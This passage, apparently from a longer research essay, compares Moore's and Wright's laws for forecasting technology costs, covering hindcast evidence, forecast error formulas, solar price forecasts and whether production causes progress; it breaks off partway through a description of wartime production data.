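Solving the second equation for time gives $t = \frac{1}{r}\log(x_t/A)$. Putting this into the first equation eliminates time:

$$y_t = B\left(\frac{x_t}{A}\right)^{-m/r}$$

This is Wright's law with exponent $w = m/r$. Conversely, if cost really depends on experience, it falls at the constant yearly rate $wr$, as under Moore's law.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, François Lafond and six colleagues estimated $m$, $r$ and $w$ separately for 51 technologies and checked whether the identity holds. The rates below are in natural logarithms, so the figures for solar modules mean cost fell by about 11% a year while experience grew by 37%.

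| Technology | Decline in cost, $m$ | Growth in experience, $r$ | Ratio, $m/r$ | Wright exponent, $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.856 | 0.849 |
| DRAM (memory chips) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.680 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.381 | 0.380 |

The last two columns nearly agree in each row. Nagy and colleagues had earlier found equally close agreement for their 62 technologies.

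The match is poorer where experience grew unevenly. For wind turbines, the ratio is 0.106 but the fitted exponent is only 0.071. Lafond and colleagues fit the exponent to yearly changes, which gives most weight to years in which experience jumped. If cost fell at its usual rate in those years, the fitted exponent would be lower than the ratio. That would be evidence for Moore's law, but the wind turbine data are noisy and cover only 19 years, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

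Because of Sahal's identity, a straight experience curve is not enough to show that growing production made a technology cheaper. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled* plots solar prices against installed capacity on logarithmic scales and calls the resulting straight line the "perfect example" of Wright's law. The line would be just as straight if solar panels had become cheaper purely because time passed, as long as capacity was growing exponentially.

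### The hindcast on 51 technologies

Lafond and colleagues also ran a hindcast in which both laws started from the latest observed cost. Each forecast used six years of data, or five yearly changes. The Moore forecast extended the average yearly change in cost. The Wright forecast used the same years to estimate how strongly cost responds to experience, then applied that estimate to the growth in experience that actually followed.

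Before the errors were pooled, each was divided by the standard deviation of that technology's yearly cost changes. A 20% miss therefore counts for less with transistors, whose cost changes vary a lot from year to year, than with beer. The two laws produced similar errors, even though the Wright forecasts used the actual future path of cumulative production.

Lafond and colleagues included only technologies whose production had grown over the period, so they dropped electric ranges, whose production had not. This choice is reasonable for studying experience curves, but it made a near tie more likely by removing some of the cases in which the two laws would disagree most.

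The researchers had to estimate how many units each industry had made before its record began. They assumed that earlier production had grown steadily at the average rate seen in the record, so starting experience (cumulative production) equals the first year's production divided by that growth rate. This makes starting experience very large for slow-growing products. Milk production grew by only 0.8% a year, so its estimated starting experience is about 125 times the first year's output. When starting experience is this large, the assumption itself makes experience grow at an almost constant rate.

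One odd result is the fitted exponent for milk, which implies that performance (which the study uses for milk in place of cost) improves sixfold with each doubling of experience. At milk's growth rate, one doubling takes about a century. The exponent is probably just the ratio of two small yearly rates rather than a measure of learning. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their method of estimating initial experience is "largely untested".

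### Why experience grows more smoothly than production

Annual production is often erratic. For primary aluminium, the yearly growth rate of production has a volatility of 0.256, but the growth rate of experience has a volatility of 0.040. Experience is steadier because it is a running total, and one unusual year changes a large total very little.

The size of the effect depends on how fast production grows. If production grows steadily at rate $g$, the latest year always accounts for the same share of all the units ever made, $s = 1 - e^{-g}$. When $g$ is 0.1, this share is 9.5%. If production growth then varies a little around $g$, the growth of experience follows approximately

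$$X_t = (1-s)X_{t-1} + sG_t$$

where $X_t$ is the growth of experience in year $t$ and $G_t$ is the growth of production. Experience growth is therefore a weighted average of past production growth, in which recent years count most. In the example, if production growth jumps from 0.1 to 0.3 for a single year, experience growth rises only to about 0.12.

An average varies less than the numbers that go into it. If each year's departure from $g$ is independent of the others, the variance (the square of the volatility) works out as

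$$\sigma_x^2 \approx \sigma_q^2\,\frac{s}{2-s} = \sigma_q^2 \tanh(g/2)$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the volatility of experience and $\sigma_q$ that of production. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to $g/2$ when $g$ is small and always stays below 1. With production growth of 0.1, the variance of experience growth is 5% of the variance of production growth, so its volatility is 22% as large. With growth of 0.3 the volatility is 39% as large. Smoothing is strongest in industries that grow slowly, because each new year adds little to what they have already made.

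Lafond and colleagues derived this rule for small fluctuations. In *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production*, Zadourian and Klümper (2017) recovered it from an exact equation that also covers large fluctuations. They found that the rule's estimates are too low when fluctuations are moderately large and too high when they are very large.

The rule is rough. For solar modules it gives a volatility of experience of 0.08, but the actual figure is 0.133. One possible reason is that solar's years of fast and slow production growth came in runs. Several fast or slow years in a row change the growth of experience much more than scattered ones do, because their effects add up instead of cancelling. Even so, solar's experience grew more smoothly than its production, which had a volatility of 0.202.

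### When Wright's law has an advantage

Smooth growth in experience deprives Wright's law of most of the advantage it might have over Moore's law. To see why, compare the expected squared log errors that Lafond and colleagues derived for the two laws. For Moore's law the formula is

$$E[e^2] = \sigma_M^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{n}\right)$$

where $h$ is the forecast horizon in years, $n$ is the number of yearly changes used in the fit and $\sigma_M$ is the volatility of cost around its trend. The first term comes from future shocks, which add up year after year. The second comes from misjudging the trend: a forecaster who gets the yearly rate slightly wrong repeats that mistake in every year of the forecast.

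The formula for Wright's law has one extra factor:

$$E[e^2] = \sigma_W^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{n}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{r_p^2 + \sigma_x^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_W$ is the volatility that remains after accounting for experience, $r_p$ is the average growth of experience in the years used for the fit, and $r_f$ is its average growth over the forecast period. If experience always grows at the same rate, $\sigma_x$ is zero and $r_f$ equals $r_p$. The extra factor is then 1 and the remaining volatilities are equal, so the two formulas are identical.

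Fluctuations in experience make the factor smaller. Under Wright's law, costs should fall unusually far in a year when experience jumps, and a large fall is easier to distinguish from random noise. A few such years help a forecaster estimate the exponent more precisely.

For most products, forecasting from cumulative production instead of time reduces the error very little. Suppose a ten-year forecast is based on five yearly changes, and cumulative production keeps growing at the same average rate as before. The typical error falls by less than half a percent if cumulative production is as volatile as it was for beer, and by about 5% if it is as volatile as it was for solar. It falls by 17% with the volatility of wind turbines, whose cumulative production was among the most erratic in the data. These figures assume that Wright's law is true and that the forecaster knows how cumulative production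 will grow.

Wright's law can also gain an advantage by explaining some of the yearly variation in cost changes that a forecaster using Moore's law has to treat as noise. This advantage has been small, as solar modules again show. The volatility of their cost changes is 0.153 around a constant trend and 0.145 around the changes that Wright's law implies, so knowing how much experience grew each year removes only about a tenth of the variance. For wind turbines, the remaining volatility is slightly larger under Wright's law than under Moore's.

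### Drivers that grow together

The same algebra applies to anything else that has grown steadily. Suppose the total number of scientific papers on solar panels had grown at a constant rate of 0.08 a year. A graph of solar costs against papers would be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with an exponent of 0.121/0.08, or about 1.5, so each doubling of the number of papers would go with a 65% fall in cost. The fit would be excellent, but it would not be evidence that writing papers makes panels cheaper.

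When two possible drivers of progress have grown steadily together, past data cannot show which one matters. Putting both into the same equation doesn't solve the problem, as in the case of the Nordhaus law. Another twenty years of data won't help much either if both drivers keep growing at their past rates. A lasting change in one driver's growth rate, while the other's stays the same, would make their effects easier to tell apart.

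AI forecasters have the same difficulty. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the premise that time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

Someone who only wants to forecast next decade's price, and expects production to keep growing as before, can use either law. Lafond and colleagues recommend Moore's law in that case because it is simpler and almost as accurate. The choice matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, since the subsidy is meant to change how fast production grows. If Wright's law is read as a claim about cause and effect, the extra production would make the technology cheaper, while under Moore's law it would not affect cost. Hindcasts give the government almost no help in choosing between the laws, because both perform almost equally well in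 them.

### Solar power at half the growth rate

Solar modules can show how quickly the forecasts separate. At the rates estimated by Lafond and colleagues, both laws forecast that the cost of a 100-dollar module will fall to 30 dollars in year 10 if production keeps growing by 37% a year. The forecasts would separate if growth slowed to 17% a year, a rate at which production takes twice as long to double.

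| Year | Experience (year 0 = 1) | Moore (dollars) | Wright (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 89 | 90 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 70 | 75 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 55 | 64 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 30 | 45 |
| 20 | 44 | 9 | 24 |

The Wright column departs from the Moore column slowly, because smoothing affects lasting changes too. Production growth halves at once, but experience growth takes years to come down. If experience growth had also halved immediately, Wright's law would forecast 55 dollars in year 10 instead of 45. (Faster production growth would separate the forecasts in the other direction, with Wright's law giving the lower cost.)

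Researchers might not be able to tell which law was right even after a ten-year slowdown. The two forecasts would differ by a factor of 1.5, but the error formula for Moore's law gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of 1.7, given solar's volatility and 40 yearly changes to estimate the trend. An actual cost of 40 dollars would therefore be unsurprising under either law. To tell the laws apart, researchers would need several technologies with slowdowns, preferably at different times.

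Solar power now seems to be entering a slowdown of roughly this kind. According to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW in 2025*, the world's total solar capacity tripled in the four years to early 2026, growing about 32% a year. But annual installations rose by only 12% in 2025. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects 547 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, down from 634 in 2025, which would be the first annual fall in more than a decade. The analysis firm BloombergNEF expects a similar figure. Both attribute the fall mainly to China, where solar producers now have to sell their electricity on the open market for much less than they used to receive.

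Total capacity keeps growing even when annual installations fall. It was 2.9 terawatts at the end of 2025 (de l'Epine 2026), which, combined with the IEA's figures for new installations, implies growth of about 28% in 2025 and 19% in 2026. Total capacity is a reasonable stand-in for experience, so experience will still have grown in 2026, though more slowly, even though annual installations will have switched from rising to falling.

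The slowdown may well last. The IEA expects installations to recover only to 632 gigawatts in 2030. If they rise evenly to that level, total capacity will grow 15% a year, reaching about 5.8 terawatts by the end of 2030. Wagenvoort and colleagues' forecasts for solar are far more optimistic than most official scenarios, but their median estimate also implies growth of only 15% a year. They estimate that solar will generate 85 petawatt-hours of electricity in 2050, about 31 times the 2025 figure.

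On the IEA's path, and with the same estimated rates as before, Moore's law forecasts that solar modules will become 45% cheaper between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030, while Wright's law forecasts a fall of 23%. The two forecast costs differ by a factor of 1.4, about the same as solar's typical five-year forecast error, so the price of solar modules in 2030 probably won't be enough by itself to show which law forecasts better.

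## How large forecast errors are and how they grow

The typical five-year error for solar, a factor of about 1.4, comes from the error formula for Moore's law. That formula depends on an assumption about how long the effects of shocks last. A shock is anything that pushes a cost off its trend, such as a silicon shortage or a price war among manufacturers. If the effects last, errors accumulate over time, whereas if they wear off, a forecast for twenty years ahead is nearly as reliable as one for next year.

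### Temporary and lasting shocks

The traditional way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the drift (the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall) and $e_t$ is that year's departure from the line. The departures are independent of each other, so if the cost is 20% above the line this year, the forecaster expects it to be back on the line next year.

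Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $n_t$ is the year's shock and its standard deviation, $K$, is the volatility. Each year now starts from wherever the last one ended, and nothing pulls the cost back to an old line. If a shock makes the cost 20% higher this year, the forecast for every later year rises by at least 20% too.

If progress follows a straight line, the forecast error is one year's departure from the line plus a small error from misjudging the slope, however far ahead the forecast is. Errors should therefore hardly grow with the forecast horizon. But when Nagy and colleagues fitted straight lines in their hindcasts, errors grew so much that the researchers needed a separate equation to describe the growth. A random walk model implies this growth without an extra equation, which is the main reason to prefer its wider forecast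 ranges.

Farmer and Lafond also found that the random walk model made more accurate forecasts on average, especially over the first few years. They could not determine whether shocks last by using the standard statistical tests, because many of their records have only 15 or 20 data points.

A temporary shock to the latest cost distorts a random walk forecast. The model estimates drift as the latest log cost minus the earliest, divided by the number of yearly changes, so the costs in between don't affect the estimate. Suppose a forecaster uses five yearly changes, and a temporary shock makes the latest cost 0.1 too high in logs. The forecast then starts 0.1 too high, and its drift is 0.02 a year too high. After ten years, the forecast is 0.3 too high in logs, which makes the predicted cost 35% too high.

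### The error formula

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, take the latest log cost and add $\tau$ years of estimated drift, $\hat\mu$. The actual log cost will equal the latest one plus $\tau$ years of true drift plus all the shocks that arrive in between. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves the log error:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

The sum on the right is the effect of future shocks. The shocks are independent and each has variance $K^2$, so their sum has variance $K^2\tau$. If they were the only source of error, the typical error would double when the forecast horizon quadrupled.

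The other part comes from misjudging the drift. An average of $m$ independent yearly changes has variance $K^2/m$. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the $\tau$ years, which multiplies the error by $\tau$ and its variance by $\tau^2$. Past shocks cause this mistake and future shocks cause the rest of the error, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

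This is the earlier formula for Moore's law in Farmer and Lafond's notation. They trace a more general version to a 1991 paper by Sampson.

The two parts of the expected squared error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For a forecast twenty years ahead, misjudged drift accounts for 80% of the expected squared error if the data contain five yearly changes, and 38% if they contain 33.

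A forecaster must also estimate the volatility, and an estimate from only five changes can be too low by chance. This increases the average squared error, relative to the estimated volatility, by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which doubles it for five changes but adds only 7% for 33. The errors also follow Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. With five changes, a 95% range has to extend 2.8 standard deviations each way instead of the usual 2.0.

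### Shocks that come in runs

So far we have assumed that the shocks are independent, but in the data a bad year tends to follow a bad year. One likely cause is that many records give the average price over a year. If a price jumps in July, that year's average includes about half of the jump and the next year's average includes the rest, so one jump looks like two rises in a row.

Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting part of each shock recur a year later:

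$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

where $v_t$ is the new shock and $\theta$ is the correlation parameter, the share of last year's shock that comes back. If $\theta$ is 0.63, a shock that adds 0.10 to log cost this year adds another 0.063 next year and then nothing more. The error formula becomes

$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = \frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[(1+\theta)^2 A - 2\theta\left(1 + \frac{A}{m}\right)\right]$$

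Here $A$ is $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the bracket from the simpler formula. With $\theta = 0$ the equation reduces to that formula. With $\theta = 0.63$ and a long record, squared errors at long range are almost twice as large, so the typical error is about 1.4 times as large. At one year the correction makes hardly any difference. Farmer and Lafond did not adjust the forecasts themselves for the correlation, because doing so improved accuracy by only a few percent.

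The table applies all three models to a technology with solar's volatility (0.15) and number of past yearly changes (33). Each entry is a one-standard-deviation forecast error. In the straight-line model, that volatility implies that departures from the line have a standard deviation of 0.106.

| Forecast horizon | Straight line, temporary shocks | Random walk | Random walk, $\theta = 0.63$ |
|---|---|---|---|
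| 1 year | factor of 1.12 | factor of 1.16 | factor of 1.16 |
| 5 years | factor of 1.12 | factor of 1.43 | factor of 1.60 |
| 10 years | factor of 1.13 | factor of 1.72 | factor of 2.07 |
| 20 years | factor of 1.14 | factor of 2.34 | factor of 3.17 |

If the line were fitted to real solar prices, the departures from it would be larger than 0.106, because prices have strayed from the trend for years at a time. The forecast range would still widen very little as the forecast looked further ahead.

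### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from the Performance Curve Database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount (at the 10% level). The 13 they dropped include petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. They selected using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved for a while and then got worse could drop out of the sample, so their forecast errors probably understate the risk of extrapolating a trend.

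Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, starting from every possible year. Each used only the latest five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. Technologies with long records account for much of the total, with American milk, which has 79 years of data, supplying 1,270 forecasts. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast, and 54 of the 121 forecasts at that length are for milk. The results changed little when Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight, or when they repeatedly removed about half of the technologies at random.

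Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility, as in the later hindcast of Wright's law. They also adjusted for how much the formula predicts errors will grow over the forecast horizon. The rescaled errors followed a single distribution, close to the predicted Student curve. A forecaster can therefore use the record of all 53 technologies to judge how far to trust a forecast range for one of them.

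Many of the 6,391 forecasts overlap, so ordinary significance tests don't apply. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated thousands of data sets with the same record lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, made forecasts from each in the same way, and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

When shocks were assumed to be independent, the predicted squared errors were only about half of those observed, so the typical predicted error was about 30% too small. Assuming correlated shocks, with a correlation parameter of 0.63, gave a good match at nearly every forecast horizon. At one and two years, the observed errors were slightly larger than predicted, but the difference could be due to chance.

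Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce that match, so it is less impressive than it sounds, although one number had to fit twenty forecast horizons at once. When they estimated the correlation directly from the individual records, the weighted average was 0.25, which their test of the error distribution rejects. The higher figure probably also makes up for other faults in the model. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* adds correlated noise to Wright's law partly to raise the predicted errors to the level of the observed ones. The parameter is best treated as a calibration that gives ranges of about the right width, whatever the reason.

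Farmer and Lafond considered two other explanations for the shortfall. Occasional very large shocks would raise errors mainly in short-range forecasts, but the shortfall extended to forecasts 20 years ahead. Shocks with very long-lasting correlations would make errors grow faster with the forecast horizon than they did.

As the data window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, errors fell roughly as the formula predicts for a technology whose drift never changes. For forecasts twenty years ahead, $\tau + \tau^2/m$ drops from 120 to 45, which cuts the typical error by 39% if shocks are independent. If drifts had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Fewer than a third of the technologies have records long enough for windows beyond 16 years, so the test can't show whether adding very old data eventually increases errors. Alberth's mixed results from giving recent years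 more weight suggest that the value of older data differs between technologies.

At long range, progress was slightly slower than forecast. This bias is not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that it is estimated from fewer and fewer technologies. It is still a little worrying, because choosing technologies that had improved over their whole record should have biased the errors toward faster progress than forecast.

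### Faster technologies are less predictable

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to do so erratically. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the 53 technologies:

$$K \approx 0.02 + 0.76 \times \text{yearly improvement rate}$$

with the improvement rate in natural logarithms. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility.

| Technology | Yearly improvement | Volatility on the fitted line | Actual volatility |
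|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| DRAM (memory chips) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The 87% figure overstates how well the line fits, because only five of the technologies improve faster than 0.12 a year (the table omits one of them, laser diodes), and those five largely determine the slope. A fit on logarithmic scales, which depends less on them, accounts for 73% of the variation. Transistors and hard disks were much steadier than the line implies, so the line gives only a rough first guess at the volatility of a technology whose record is too short to measure it directly.

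Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected the pattern. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, as investors in shares do, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. For instance, if some years bring twice the usual progress and others bring none, technologies that usually progress faster will have larger swings.

The cost of a fast-improving technology in a given year is harder to forecast than that of a slow one, but the year in which it will reach a given cost can be easier to forecast. The following examples are ten-year forecasts based on ten yearly changes, assuming independent shocks and volatilities from the fitted line. For a technology whose cost falls by 0.50 natural log units a year, the typical error is a factor of 6, which equals 3.6 years of progress. For one whose cost falls by 0.02 a year, the typical error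 is only 17%, but that equals nearly eight years of progress.

### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in a trend, such as the upward turn in the construction costs of American coal plants after 1970. The random walk with drift doesn't allow for such breaks because its drift is constant. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in their data.

Breaks still affect the error ranges because the hindcasts include forecasts made just before a break, which miss badly. Farmer and Lafond chose the correlation parameter to match the pooled errors from all the hindcasts, including these. The resulting ranges therefore allow for breaks as common and as large as those in the sample.

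This allowance is an average, and it scales with each technology's volatility. Suppose a technology's log cost has been falling by 0.10 a year and the rate halves just after a forecast. Ten years later the log cost is 0.5 above the forecast, which makes the cost 1.65 times what was forecast. That error is well inside the 95% range at solar's volatility of 0.15, but just outside it at a volatility of 0.05 with an equally long record. A long, smooth record gives a narrow range, so a break in such a record is more surprising. The ranges also can't cover a kind of break that never happened to any of the 53 technologies.

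### The solar module forecast

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The 33 yearly changes in module cost gave a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. The volatility is fairly high partly because costs moved far from their trend in the early 2000s.

For 2030, 17 years ahead, the drift lowers the log cost by 1.7, which gives a median forecast of 15 cents. The formula with correlated shocks gives a standard deviation of 1.03 in log cost and a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. The 2030 price has about a 5% chance of exceeding the 2013 price, because the log cost would have to be more than 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, above the forecast. Assuming independent shocks instead lowers that chance to just over 1%, and assuming temporary shocks lowers it to practically zero.

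The same method gives the chance that one technology will undercut another. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose cost stays flat on average. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after 11 years, however volatile the rival's cost is. After 20 years, the chance is 78% if the rival's cost is constant, and 71% if it is as volatile as solar's and the two costs vary independently.

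The forecast's median for 2023 was 30 cents per watt. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost at about $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or 23 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. Module costs were about two and a half years ahead of the forecast.

The median forecast for 2025 was 25 cents, with a 95% range from 5 cents to $1.23. The actual price depends on which modules one counts. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives average European prices of 27 cents for two-sided modules, the most widely sold kind, and 15 cents for "high efficiency" ones. An industry survey reported by the website Human Progress gives about 9 cents at the end of 2025. Overall US prices rose by a little over a third after 2013, so these are about 20, 11 and 7 cents in 2013 dollars. The median forecast was therefore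 too high by a factor of 1.2, 2.2 or 3.7, respectively.

None of these prices exactly continues the series behind the forecast. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) extends that series with a benchmark price for modules sold in Europe. This is a reasonable choice, but European prices can differ from prices elsewhere.

All three prices are inside the 95% range, though 7 cents is near the bottom. This only weakly supports the method, because the top of the range is 25 times the bottom. Module prices would have been inside it even if they had not fallen at all after 2013. The hindcasts are much better evidence that ranges of this width are about right.

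The low prices of 2025 may also overstate how much cheaper modules have become to make. Dardour and colleagues report that module prices fell by roughly two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories, and that companies in China often sold modules near or below the cost of making them. Prices rose by 5–14% in early 2026. A forecaster who starts a new random walk from the 2025 price assumes that the glut's effect on prices is permanent, so the forecast will be too low if much of that effect is temporary.

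### The solar electricity forecast

Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. That forecast can now also be checked against the actual value. The range shows the expected size of the error, so it is narrower than a 95% range, and the actual value would fall outside it fairly often even if the method were good.

The forecast was for home systems, whose electricity usually costs more than that from large plants in the same country, according to REGlobal's *Key findings of “Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2019” report by IRENA*. Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from large plants to cost about two thirds as much, which implies a forecast of 4 cents for large plants, with a range of 2 to 8. IRENA put the actual average for new large solar plants in 2020 at 5.7 cents, or a little under 5 cents in 2009 dollars.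 The original forecast almost matched the 5.7 cents, but the adjusted one, which is the fairer comparison, was too optimistic by about a fifth. That is still very good for a forecast 11 years ahead.

Their forecast for 2030 looks less likely to be accurate. It was 2 cents for home systems, or about 1.3 cents for large plants, and the large-plant figure is roughly 2 cents in 2025 dollars. Dardour and colleagues report that electricity from new large plants cost 6.1 cents in 2020, 4.3 cents in 2023 and 4.4 cents in 2025, so the cost would have to fall by more than half in five years to reach the forecast. They expect the cost of building a plant to fall by only about 40% over the decade to 2035. The actual cost of electricity in 2030 will probably be well above the central forecast but still within its very wide range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

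The same kind of extrapolation was too pessimistic about the cost of solar modules and now looks too optimistic about the cost of solar electricity. Modules are now a small part of the cost of building a plant. Together with inverters, they average 35% of it in the countries that Dardour and colleagues compared. The cost of electricity also depends on sunshine and interest rates. In 2025 the average cost of building a plant fell by 6%, but the electricity got no cheaper, mainly because financing became more expensive in China.

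## Whether production causes progress

Governments that subsidise a young technology often expect the extra production to move it down its experience curve until it can compete without subsidies. This works only if producing more of the technology causes its cost to fall.

### The causal argument

The case for such a subsidy has four premises:

- Unit cost falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of experience.
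- Production did not grow simply because the product was getting cheaper.
- Nothing else that grew alongside production, such as research spending, explains the fall in cost.
- Units made because of a subsidy lower cost as much as units made for ordinary buyers.

Hindcasts test only whether the steady percentage fall in price continues. In *How useful are learning curves, really?*, Clancy gives an example in which Wright's law would forecast perfectly even though cumulative production has no effect on price. Suppose research makes solar panels 20% cheaper every two years, and buyers double their purchases whenever the price falls by 20%. The industry has made 0.4 megawatts of panels so far, half of them in the last two years. In the two years after the next price cut, it makes 0.4 megawatts, which brings the total to 0.8. In the two years after the following cut, it makes 0.8, which brings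 the total to 1.6. Each doubling of cumulative production comes with a 20% fall in price, just as it has for real solar panels. But if a government ordered an extra megawatt, the price would fall no faster.

If low prices raise sales, hindcasts may make Wright's law look better at forecasting than it is, because they use actual production figures, which partly reflect the prices being predicted.

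### Cheaper goods sell more

In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2014) turned this objection into a small model. Cost follows Nordhaus's mixed law of time and experience, and sales depend on cost:

$$y_t = B e^{-at} x_t^{-b}, \qquad q_t = D\, y_t^{-\varepsilon} e^{dt}$$

Here $a$ is the rate of progress from outside the industry and $b$ is the true effect of experience. The elasticity $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%, and $d$ is the growth in demand from other causes, such as rising incomes. Price equals cost, and $B$ and $D$ are constants.

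If production grows steadily, experience grows at the same rate, $r$. Cost then falls at rate $m$, where

$$m = a + br, \qquad r = d + \varepsilon m$$

An analyst who plots cost against experience will find the exponent $w = m/r$, as in Sahal's identity. Solving the two equations gives

$$w = \frac{a + bd}{d + a\varepsilon}$$

In Clancy's example, $b$ and $d$ are both zero, so $w$ is $1/\varepsilon$. The slope of the experience curve then depends only on how buyers respond to price.

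For a less extreme case, suppose the true learning rate is 10% per doubling ($b = 0.152$), $a$ and $d$ are both 0.05 a year, and the elasticity is 2. Cost then falls at 0.083 a year and experience grows at 0.216, so $w$ is 0.384 and the analyst reports a learning rate of 23%. A government that relied on this estimate and paid for enough extra production to double experience would expect to lower cost by 23%, but the extra experience would lower it by only 10%. If the true learning rate were zero, the analyst would still report 21%.

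If there is no outside progress ($a$ is zero), $w$ equals $b$ however strongly buyers respond to price. If $a$ is positive, $w$ is too high even when buyers ignore price, but adding a time trend can then correct it, provided experience grows unevenly enough to be distinguished from the trend. When buyers do respond to price, a time trend is not enough, because a chance cost cut raises sales in the same year, which looks like an effect of experience. Thompson simulated an industry in which cost depended only on time and on lingering random shocks, and the usual regressions still showed an effect of experience.

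A clean test therefore needs production that doesn't respond to price and doesn't grow smoothly.

### Research and other hidden causes

The effects of other changes in a factory can also be mistaken for the effects of experience. American yards built 2,458 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, between December 1941 and December 1944. A well-known 1965 study by Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to learning. According to the literature review in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), Thompson later compiled better data on the yards' capital and found that most of the improvement came from added capital. Management seems to have mattered too, since progress varied more from yard to yard than between types of ship in the same yard.

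The effect of research spending is harder to separate from that of experience because both often grow steadily. In studies of renewable energy, Söderholm and Sundqvist found that a time trend tended to capture the effect of research. Progress can also look steady even when it takes much more research to sustain. According to estimates cited by the OECD, the research effort behind each doubling of transistors per chip grew nearly twentyfold while the doubling time stayed the same.

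In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly without any commercial production. Wright's law cannot explain these improvements, because it predicts progress from cumulative production, which was zero throughout. The gains came from deliberate research that introduced new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* that new materials made most of the rapid improvements possible.

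These cases show that technologies can improve without commercial production. They don't show how often this happens, because Funk and Magee picked technologies that had improved. Production may still matter once sales begin, and the study leaves the relative size of the two effects to further research.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, looked for technologies in which effort, measured by the number of patents, had grown unevenly. They compared performance with time and with patents in 28 fields of technology. An exponential trend in time fitted well in all 28 ($r^2$ above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit). A power law in patents, the same form as Wright's law, fitted very poorly in nine ($r^2$ below 0.5). The 2014 working paper reports that performance grew exponentially even where patents did not.

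This is evidence that patents are not the driver of progress, but only indirect evidence that production isn't. The study had production data for just one field, integrated circuits. A high $r^2$ against time is also easy to get for anything that has improved for decades. The working paper concluded that Moore's law better describes long-run progress across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory.

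### A car plant and a war

Learning inside a single factory is well documented. Clancy describes a study by Levitt, List and Syverson of a redesigned car plant's first year, during which its equipment hardly changed. The defect rate fell in a straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic scales. In one case, staff traced two badly fitting parts to variation in a plastic moulding and changed the plastic's composition. A second shift started midway through the year, and its defect rate on its first full day matched the existing shift's, so the plant had built the lessons into its procedures. The study covered only one plant and measured defects instead of costs.

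American military production in the Second World War comes closer to a clean test across many products. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders depended on military needs. Price was one of the government's 12 criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but it was left off the shorter list of March 1942. An official review of procurement in 1943 stated that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

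Orders also fell as abruptly as they rose. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and was making far fewer by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling more or less continuously, in close to a straight line when plotted against experience on logarithmic scales. Under Goddard's law, the drop in output should have made the cars more expensive.

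Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data:

- monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 from Ford's archives
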